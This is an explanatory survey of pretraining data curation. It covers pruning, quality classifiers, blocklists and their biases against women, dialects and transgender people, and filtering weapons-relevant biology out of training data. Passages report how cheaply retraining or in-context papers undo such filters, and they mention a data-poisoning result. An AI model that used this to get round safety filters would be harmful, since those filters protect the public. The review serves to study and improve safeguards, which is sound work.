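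Deleting examples by difficulty doesn't have the same effect. Suppose the developer instead removes the half of the data closest to the class centers. This leaves about 36% of the narrow class and 64% of the wide one, close to the ideal proportions. But it removes nothing near the threshold, where the two classes overlap, so the best threshold stays at about −0.17, whereas deleting examples at random in the same proportions does move it.

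DRoP applies this idea to real datasets, using each class's error rate in place of its standard deviation. A preliminary model trained on all the data gives the accuracy rₖ for class k on held-out examples. If the developer wants to keep a fraction d of the whole dataset, the quota for class k is:

dₖ = d · (1 − rₖ)/Z, where Z = Σ (1 − rₖ)Nₖ/N

Nₖ is the number of examples in class k, and N is the total across all classes. With two equally large classes, accuracies of 90% and 60%, and a target of keeping half the data, DRoP keeps 20% of the first class and 80% of the second. If a class's quota exceeds 100%, DRoP keeps the whole class and divides the excess among the other classes. It deletes examples at random within each class.

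A network trained on all of CIFAR-100 had 35.8% accuracy on the worst class. After DRoP removed half of the data, worst-class accuracy was 45.4%, though average accuracy fell by just under 6%. Giving difficult classes more weight in the loss, without deleting any data, improved worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 percentage points.

Random selection is useful in other settings too. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data Pruning and Neural Scaling Laws*, cite earlier tests in which random pruning beat most other methods when 30% or less of the data remained. Raju, Daruwalla and Lipasti (2021), in *Accelerating Deep Learning with Dynamic Data Pruning*, found that the ranking of many images changed during training and between runs. Drawing a new random 20% of CIFAR-10 every ten epochs (passes through the selected data) lowered accuracy by only 3.5% and did better than a fixed subset chosen by EL2N or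 forgetting counts.

### Rare behaviors have no class labels

DRoP requires a class label for every training example, and web pages don't come labeled as moral dilemmas or refusals. Clusters of embeddings could replace the labels in some cases. Sorscher and colleagues found that clusters matched some ImageNet classes well, such as snakes, but other classes were spread over many clusters. Refusals would probably be spread out too, because text embeddings mainly reflect a text's subject and people refuse requests about many subjects.

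A classifier could label the documents instead, and it wouldn't have to be very precise to protect a rare class. Suppose 100 documents in a corpus of 10 million contain a certain kind of dilemma. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else would flag 90 dilemmas and about 10,000 other documents. Fewer than 1% of the flagged documents would be dilemmas, but exempting them all from pruning would add back at most about 0.1% of the original corpus. The 10 dilemmas the classifier missed could still be pruned, and they might be the most unusual ones.

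Vysogorets and colleagues also tested DRoP on groups within a class, using photographs of land birds and water birds. Most of the water birds appear against water, so networks often classify by the background and get a water bird in a forest wrong. In moral edge cases, too, the usual cue leads to the wrong answer. DRoP greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, but it required labels for the background of every photograph as well as the bird. To use it on moral text, a developer would have to identify the misleading cue in advance.

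DRoP's formula also assumes the developer wants fewer errors in every class. If a model did badly on questions about a hazardous technical field, the formula would keep more text from that field, so a developer would have to set the quota for dual-use knowledge separately.

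## Quality classifiers and word blocklists

Perplexity and most other pruning scores depend on how a model handles a document. A quality classifier instead measures how closely a document resembles text that the developer considers good. A word blocklist removes any text that contains a listed word. Developers use both to remove junk and abuse, but both can also remove text that only discusses harm.

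### How a quality classifier is built

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build a quality classifier. The developer collects a reference set of good text, such as Wikipedia articles or answers to instructions, and an equally large random sample of web pages. A small model turns each document into an embedding. A logistic regression then learns to tell the two sets apart, and its output, between 0 and 1, is the document's quality score. The developer scores a sample of the web and sets a threshold that keeps the desired fraction, such as the top 10%.

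Nobody has to label a page as bad. The random web sample takes that role, even though it contains good pages too. A perfect classifier would give document x the score:

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_ref(x) is how common such documents are in the reference set, and p_web(x) is how common they are on the web. Suppose personal accounts of recovering from addiction make up one in 100,000 web pages and one in 20,000 reference documents. They are five times as common in the reference set, so they score 5/6, or 0.83, and their rarity does not lower the score. If the reference set contains none, they score 0 and the threshold removes them all. Real classifiers generalize from similar documents, so a genre missing from the reference set may score above 0, but its scores still tend to be lower.

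Putting a genre in the reference set doesn't guarantee that the filter will keep it either, because the formula also penalizes text that is common on the web. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on text filtered more and more strictly. Scores on school science questions generally improved, but with most reference sets, the models eventually became worse at predicting the reference text itself. The researchers also split one reference set into tenths by quality score. Stricter filtering steadily improved predictions of the top tenth but made predictions of the bottom tenth, which most resembled ordinary web text, much worse. So a developer who added polite refusals to the reference set might still filter out most refusals found on the web if those are worded like everyday messages.

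Some developers score safety separately. In the CuraWeb project, Li and colleagues used a model to rate each document's writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and dropped any document that fell below the threshold on even one. This reduced the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. Such a rule removes a well-written page if the model wrongly considers it unsafe, and can remove a harmless but rambling personal account for lack of coherence.

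### How a blocklist removes text

The blocklist used for the C4 corpus removes a whole page if any listed word appears on it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that only 31% of the excluded pages sampled were in clusters of mostly sexual content. Other clusters covered subjects such as medicine, science and law.

A rule that removes any page containing a listed word is more likely to remove long documents. Suppose each sentence on some subject has a 0.5% chance of containing a listed word, independently of the others. A page of 10 sentences then has a 95% chance of being kept (0.995¹⁰), compared with 37% for a page of 200 sentences. Memoirs, court judgments and interview transcripts are therefore more likely to be removed than short posts on the same subject.

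Deleting only the sentence that contains a blocklisted word keeps more text but can distort the rest. If a woman quotes the threat that made her leave her husband and the filter deletes that sentence, the model trains on her decision without the reason for it.

A blocklist can also work on web addresses. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes a list of 4.6 million blocked domains, combined with a score for suspicious words in other addresses. This method keeps the pages of a clinic that uses sexual terms in its text but not in its address, though it also removes harmless pages on blocked domains. Address filters can have little effect on corpus size. In the pipeline that *Olmo 3* (2025) describes, they removed 0.9% of 252.6 billion documents, while limits on document length removed 40%.

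### When harmful and harmless text share words

A survivor's account of an assault, a medical page about injuries and an abusive message can all contain the same blocklisted word. The word indicates what the text is about, or sometimes only how someone talks, but whether the text is harmful depends on how the writer uses it.

Some matches have nothing to do with harm. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) checked sentences that name a person against two word lists. The five most frequent matches for a list of hate terms included "slave", which would flag a lot of writing about history, and "married to", which would flag ordinary biographies. The top five for the list used with C4 included "dick", which is also a man's name.

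Blocklists also miss harmful text that avoids the listed words. For example, in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two word lists and two classifiers all failed to flag an advertisement for sexual webcam shows. One of those classifiers, trained to detect toxic comments, did flag a sentence about how doctors examine warts.

Classifiers that rely on word counts have a similar weakness. They add up a weight for each word and ignore word order, so "the guard threatened the prisoner" and "the prisoner threatened the guard" get the same score. Embeddings preserve more context, but as with semantic deduplication, they may barely reflect the detail that shows who did wrong.

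### Seven filters on the same pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters by running them on the same five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They identified people named in the documents, looked them up in a database built from Wikidata, and grouped them by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonized countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions each filter would remove.

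| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Word list of hate terms | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Toxicity classifier: Perspective | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Toxicity classifier: FastText | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Toxicity classifier: profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality classifier: Wikipedia as reference | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
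| Quality classifier: OpenWebText as reference | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The C4 word list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men, partly because the two groups appear in different contexts. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, but it was not among the five most common in the full sample.

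The quality classifiers removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women, and they had a far larger effect on the final mix. Women account for 21.5% of mentions. At the removal rates in the table, the C4 word list would lower this share to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText classifier would raise it to 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text systematically make women less visible in training data. Most of those filters do lower women's share, but the effect of a developer's chosen quality classifier could easily outweigh theirs.

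The choice of toxicity classifier also matters because different ones flag different text. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged.

Both quality classifiers kept sentences flagged as toxic at a higher rate than sentences overall. The Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those flagged by a word list or toxicity classifier (the paper also gives the second figure as 93.5%). The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of flagged ones. The flagged share of the corpus would therefore rise by 6–10% with the first classifier and by 26% with the second, using the formula q′ = q · r / R.

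Many flagged sentences are harmless, so this doesn't prove that toxic text became more common. A quality classifier that favors news and encyclopedic writing could be keeping sentences about slavery or sexual health that the other filters had wrongly flagged. Either way, a high quality score is poor evidence that a text is safe.

### The same groups flagged twice

A finished model often runs alongside a guardrail, a second model that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested whether guardrails have the same biases as pretraining filters. They ran four filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl that mention gender or a region of origin. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system flagged.

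| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Llama Guard | 19.4 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge | 31.3 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1 | 56.5 | 43.6 | 68.3 |

The guardrails come from different organizations with different definitions of harm, but all three flagged mentions of women and transgender people more often. Two of them also agreed moderately with the word list, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Training data may therefore contain less text about these groups, and a guardrail may then block some of what the model writes about them.

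The rates look very high because they cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. This also makes the groups hard to compare. Suppose the four filters together flag 2% of sentences about transgender people and 6% of those about cisgender people. At the rates in the table, the word list would then flag 1.5% of all sentences about transgender people and 2.9% of those about cisgender people, reversing the table's order. The overall rates may well follow the same order as the table, but the table alone can't establish that.

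The word list flagged 99.3% of mentions of Central Americans, the highest rate, while the HateBERT classifier flagged 0.4%. A few pages that repeat similar sentences could produce such an extreme result, since the analysis included regions with as few as 50 sentences.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures overstate how often the systems are wrong on ordinary web text. The students most often wanted to keep a sentence because it contained practical information, as the one about warts did. They would have kept another 16 because the sentences were first-person testimony.

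None of the four filters screens for dual-use knowledge. Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, Llama Guard classified some as unsafe, and 6.7% of those were about weapons capable of mass harm. Removing this text requires other tools, such as O'Brien and colleagues' list of biology terms.

### Dialect as a marker of low quality

Filters can also penalize the way people write. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 12 pretraining corpora. A classifier trained on tweets found it in 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 and in 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

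Their counts for C4 show the effect of the blocklist alone. The list reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by about 8%, but it reduced the number that the classifier labeled as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, or by 37%.

Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave lower average scores to African American Language than to White Mainstream English, the variety typical of Wikipedia. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, so filters with a formal reference set don't always penalize informal dialects.

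The number of documents a filter removes from a group depends on the threshold as well as the group's average score. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of the same width, and one group's average is half a standard deviation lower. A threshold that keeps 50% of the higher group keeps 31% of the lower one. A stricter threshold that keeps 10% of the higher group keeps only 4% of the lower one, so the same gap in scores leaves the lower group more underrepresented when filtering is strict.

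The dialect labels are also unreliable. Three native speakers checked texts from C4 and found features of African American Language in only 23% of those the classifier labeled most confidently. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The filter comparison used only documents with high classifier confidence, so some of the low scores may reflect spam.

Despite that uncertainty, the result matters for other rare text, such as refusals, apologies and arguments about right and wrong, which people often express in informal language. A filter that treats informal wording as low quality might remove many of these exchanges, but none of these studies counted them.

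### Safe, topical or toxic

Filters could make fewer of these errors by separating topical text from toxic text, as Mendu and colleagues do. They label each page as safe, topical or toxic in five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. In the self-inflicted harm category, a clinical guideline on eating disorders is topical, and a page that encourages anorexia is toxic. A developer can then remove the toxic pages and keep the topical ones.

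The labeling system is a set of detailed instructions for GPT-4o, tested on 491 pages that two experts had labeled. Precision is the percentage of pages flagged as toxic that were toxic, and recall is the percentage of toxic pages that the system flagged.

| Category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 73% | 61% |
| Ideological harm | 80% | 57% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 87% |
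| Illegal activities | 77% | 77% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 59% | 83% |
| Any toxic content | 87% | 79% |

On the same pages, Perspective had a precision of 80% and a recall of 51%. The new system did better mainly by finding toxic pages that Perspective missed.

Because precision for self-inflicted harm is low, the filter could remove useful text. The test contained 12 toxic pages on self-harm and 38 topical ones, such as pages about recovery programs and clinical advice. Judging from the figures, the system flagged 17 pages, 10 of them toxic. If the other seven were all topical, the filter would remove 18% of the pages that could teach a model how to talk about self-harm responsibly. The sample is small, so the true rate could be quite different.

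Mendu and colleagues trace the errors in the hate and violence category to pages that report a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. These pages present the hate or violence as wrong, so they are useful moral examples. Confusing reporting with promotion can also cause the opposite error, where a hateful page passes as news.

GPT-4o is too expensive to run on billions of pages, so Mendu and colleagues used its labels to train HarmFormer, a model with 149 million parameters. HarmFormer reached 88% precision and 81% recall for toxic content overall, but only 59% precision and 44% recall for hate and violence. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels, so they don't count the mistakes HarmFormer learned from GPT-4o. Many of its false alarms were again pages that report harm.

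### From documents to model behavior

Of the studies that measured these filters' biases or errors, only the one by Nait Saada and colleagues trained language models on filtered text. Its models had between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and it tested general abilities such as answering school science questions. Both papers by Stranisci's teams and the one by Deas and colleagues only counted or scored text. Mendu and colleagues trained a model, HarmFormer, but only to label pages.

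Mendu and colleagues tested six existing base models by having them continue 10,376 snippets of web text. The continuations were toxic 27% of the time overall and 76% of the time when the snippet was already toxic. The models differed in more than how their developers had filtered the data, so these results don't show the effect of filtering. The paper leaves training on filtered data to future work.

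Small differences in removal rates probably have little effect on what a model knows. In Lu and Zhang's experiment with invented biographies, recall rose by 60 percentage points when exposures increased tenfold. At that rate, the C4 word list would lower recall about Western women by about one point, because it would remove 4.2% of exposures. The list removed 37% of documents labeled African American Language, and a loss of that size would lower recall by about 12 points. Learning a dialect may not work like learning a fact, so the 12-point estimate is only a rough guide.

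The blocklist's effect on the listed words is much larger. A page-level list removes every page on which a listed slur appears in a recognized spelling, including pages where people condemn it, explain its history or describe being called it. A model can't learn these uses of the word from the remaining text, and reweighting that text can't restore them. Nait Saada and colleagues found that training on documents with high quality scores did not consistently make models better at predicting documents with low ones, which suggests that other text may not fill such gaps.

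## Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Topic filters deliberately change what a model knows about dangerous subjects, whereas word lists and quality classifiers often do so by accident. A developer might want a model that knows little about the biology most relevant to weapons but is still good at ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested whether filtering can achieve this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data.

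The researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from the DCLM web corpus. The last 50 billion were used in a final stage called annealing, which included more scientific papers and instructions. The researchers used WMDP-Bio as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. It is a public benchmark of biology questions that experts consider related to weapons but harmless in themselves.

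### How the filter works

The researchers began with 15,231 scientific papers on the target subject. A language model picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, then checked that each term was relevant on its own. The final list of 6,178 terms flagged 98% of the target documents in a labeled test set, but only 44% of the flagged documents were on the subject.

That 44% would be much lower on the web, because over a third of the test documents were on the subject. The classifier that reviews flagged documents gives a rough idea of how much lower. The word list alone removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, and adding the classifier, with its cutoff at 0.5, reduced this to 0.94%. If the classifier was about right, nearly nine in ten of the documents that the word list removed were harmless.

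O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much data rather than too little. For the models in their main tests, they either used the word list alone or lowered the classifier's cutoff to 0.0105. Building and running the complete two-step filter took 0.83% of the compute used to train a model.

### What the filtered models didn't know

Multiple-choice tests can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Three other language models answered 50–55% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly when shown only the answer options. Guessing would get 25%, and always picking the longest option gets 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone.

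They also used a cloze test, in which the model sees the question but no list of options. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, adjusts for length, and picks the answer with the highest score. The model can't compare the options, so clues in their wording help it less.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. MMLU is a test of academic knowledge, and the general average combines it with three tests of common sense and language understanding.

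| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

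On the cloze test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, but on multiple choice they kept 50–65% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. They may have eliminated wrong options using general biology or clues that the three other models had missed. Such clues clearly helped them on the 405 dropped questions, where two of the filtered models scored 49% and 57%.

Another possible explanation for the lower scores is that filtering removed multiple-choice questions, which made the models worse at the format. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on about 99,000 additional multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points, so the gap remained.

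### Replacing the removed text

The word list also removes ordinary biology, so if a developer repeats the remaining corpus to fill a fixed training budget, the model will train on less biology of every kind.

O'Brien and colleagues instead replaced the removed text with its closest harmless substitutes, documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved. In the annealing stage, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%. The MMLU score was 43.2% with the word list alone in both stages. Adding the classifier in annealing raised it to 44.8%, almost the same as without any filter. Each row of the table describes a single model, so a difference of a point or two could be chance.

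### Retraining and open books

Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can train it on the subject that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues did this for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the circuit-broken ones. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores, presumably because those models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

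This resistance is still cheap to overcome. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that one of these retraining runs would cost about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that compute is not much of an obstacle, but argue that good data could be. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and collecting truly hazardous text would require rarer expertise.

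How hard it is to obtain the removed data depends on the field. For models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, most of the relevant data is public. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins and close relatives from the training data of such models, which made them worse on viral proteins and had little effect on others. Retraining on the removed sequences restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model (3 billion parameters).

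Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A model that can search the web is in a similar position. Adding circuit breaking to filtering largely prevented the models from using the abstracts, but no defense they tested withstood retraining combined with an abstract in the prompt.

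The researchers also tried to go further than deletion by adding rewritten papers full of false biology to the annealing data, hoping that the models would learn wrong answers. But on most tests, the fake papers raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject more often than they lowered them. The researchers suspect that the papers taught the models enough about the style of the field to guess better.

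### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported a similar experiment at Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained a small language model to recognize harmful content, scored every document with it, and removed those that scored above a cutoff. They replaced the removed documents with text from a larger pool, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples.

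Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, code and prose did not fall significantly. However, the unfiltered model had little measurable hazardous knowledge to lose, since its 33.7% is below the 46% scored on the biology questions by always picking the longest option.

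The experiment also showed that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well it filters. The most accurate of the six classifiers was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers tried it as a second step after the small classifier. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained without a filter. Chen and colleagues had tested their classifiers on documents written by language models, and they suspect that real web pages were too different from those documents.

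### A dispute over the cost to science

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company chose not to rely on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects. Broader filters had mixed results, and Wei expected that a filter strong enough to make a model unhelpful for weapons work would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model would be far less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen requests and answers, because it can update them when someone finds a way around them. Wei said the balance might be different for subjects with few legitimate uses.

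Kyle O'Brien, who led the 6.9-billion-parameter study, replied that Wei had left out the details needed to judge this. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had filtered with a simple word list or in several steps, whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from neighboring fields, and whether it had run full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. The question about replacement came from O'Brien's own project, where adding extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

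O'Brien also suggested a way to avoid the tradeoff. A developer could train one model on filtered data for nearly all users, then continue training a copy on the removed text for registered scientists. Wei's preferred safeguard, classifiers, works only if the company runs the model itself, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out.

The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. O'Brien's models lost nearly all measurable knowledge on the cloze test with little drop in their general scores, which counts against the claim that precise filtering is impossible. But the models were small, and the tests resembled textbook questions. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had used tests of that kind or practical tasks designed by experts, and the same question applies to his own study. The open-book result supports Wei's point about tools. Filtering may add little for a company that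 hosts its own model and already has good classifiers, but it is one of the few safeguards that users of an open-weight model can't just switch off.

OpenAI filtered the training data for its open-weight model. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the model card, which mentions removing harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", before training.

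### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If a travel memoir includes one paragraph about a hospital stay, a document-level filter for medical content must either keep that paragraph or discard the whole memoir. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the medical tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve ordinary biology.

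They tested two methods. With masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. The loss becomes:

L = −(1/M) · Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, and M is the number of non-medical tokens. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, which keeps the token out of the model's input but leaves gaps in the text.

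To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with unfiltered models that predicted medical text equally badly:

slowdown = C / C₀(L)

C is the compute used to train the filtered model, L is its loss on medical text, and C₀(L) is the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. A slowdown of 10 means an unfiltered model would need a tenth of the compute to predict medical text equally well.

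For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. The second figure is probably an extrapolation, because the largest model used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and compute grows with the square of model size at the training lengths used. But other tests also showed a large effect. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on subjects outside biology and medicine.

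Token filtering has an advantage because knowledge is unevenly spread within documents. For example, *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for tracing what a model learned from which text, retrained one of O'Brien's filtered models on biology papers and estimated how much each token had helped it on WMDP-Bio. Removing the tokens with the greatest estimated effect raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing tokens at random.

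### The cost of labeling errors

Trillions of tokens are too many to label by hand, so Rathi and Radford used a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which respond to medical content. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these medical features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens with weaker activity. They trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on these labels and used it to label the rest of the corpus.

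The researchers then made the classifier worse on purpose by flipping some of its labels at random. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though each further increase had a smaller effect. A developer can compensate by lowering the cutoff, which catches nearly all medical tokens but also many harmless ones. Large models can still learn the harmless subjects from the remaining data, but stricter filters made the models somewhat worse at everything.

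When the researchers labeled whole documents and gave every token its document's label, classifiers trained on these rough labels filtered almost as well as those trained on precise labels.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to make mislabeled documents less harmful in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), keeps the dangerous text in the corpus but directs what the model learns from it into a small set of parameters. In one experiment, these parameters belonged to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other units in each layer.

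When a classifier flags a text, the text passes through the whole model, but training on it changes only a set of removable parameters. These parameters are switched off for clearly harmless text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text that the classifier is unsure about trains the whole model normally. After training, the developer sets the removable parameters to zero.

The method tolerates unflagged documents because the removable parameters soon specialize in the subject. Training on an unflagged document about that subject then mostly changes those parameters too, even though nothing restricts the updates to them.

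To measure how much still gets through, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They defined leakage as:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unflagged Spanish tokens)

When 144 million Spanish tokens went unflagged, a 64-million-parameter model trained with SGTM learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Ordinary filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but no one knows whether the trend continues beyond these tiny models. In a separate test on Wikipedia, SGTM needed 5–6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

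In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In their main experiment, each subject supplied only about 0.25% of the training tokens, which is closer to the share of web text that is dangerous. Removing a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. When only some of the documents had labels, removing the module worked far better than filtering. One training run gives a developer every combination of subjects, so producing O'Brien's separate public and specialist versions takes much less compute.

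### How much retraining undoes a filter

Estimates of how much training it takes to reteach a filtered subject vary widely. The table shows how many tokens on the subject each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss. Unlearning means training a finished model to lose knowledge it already has. The suppression method comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which filtered out medical documents and also adjusted the model every 50 steps to make some of the removed documents less likely.

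| Study | Parameters | Subject | Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Filtering and suppression | 2.09 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Unlearning | 13 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Document filtering | 85 million |
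| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | SGTM | 92 million |

The two figures for document filtering differ by a factor of 850, probably because of how the studies measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on educational web pages but measured loss on medical research papers. Even their unfiltered model had probably seen few such papers, so a filtered one could catch up by learning what papers look like, without learning much medicine. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested on Wikipedia, so their filtered model could not catch up this way. Their corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and the filtered model needed more than half that amount to catch up.

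The advantage of filtering over unlearning also varies. In the Wikipedia experiment, filtering took about 6.5 times as many tokens to undo as unlearning. For Rathi and Radford's largest models, the ratio was only 1.5 for document filtering but 13 for token removal. These results suggest that filtering whole documents makes relearning somewhat slower, and that also removing scattered fragments makes it much slower.

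### Larger models and stricter filters

Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. They compared each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size. The unfiltered models improve faster with size, so a larger filtered model doesn't necessarily know less about the removed subject than a smaller one.

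Protein models show most clearly that filtered models can still improve with scale. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well models could predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the average correlation between their predictions and laboratory results rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The gap widened, but the filtered model still gained 36% as much. If knowledge becomes dangerous at a certain level, a large enough filtered model might still reach that level.

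Models may get some of that knowledge from related subjects. Fine-tuning the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on laboratory data about non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that researchers still don't know when harmless data can teach a dangerous ability, or whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

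### Why a few missed documents may not matter

Suppose a filter catches 98% of the documents on a subject, and 500 of those documents state a certain technical fact. About 10 of the 500 would remain. Lu and Zhang's model seldom learned a fact from so few documents, so a model trained on the filtered corpus would probably not know this one. A fact stated in 20,000 documents would still appear in 400, and the model would probably still learn it. Filtering therefore works best on obscure facts, which may be the most important ones to remove, since anyone can easily look up the common ones.

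The missed documents are also likely to be less informative than the removed ones. O'Brien's word list only misses documents that contain fewer than two of its 6,178 technical terms, and such documents can rarely explain a technical procedure in detail.

This reasoning is weaker for skills, because every missed document can teach the same skill. In the experiment with Spanish stories, ordinary filtering lost much of its effect when even a little Spanish remained. Rathi and Radford also note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

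Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 planted documents worked at every model size raises a similar concern. Shilov and colleagues conclude that larger models will need more accurate filters. This is plausible for a single behavior that every document repeats, but a field of science combines separate facts and general skills, and no study has yet measured how each responds to the same number of documents that the filter misses.

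### What ordinary curation does to the same subject

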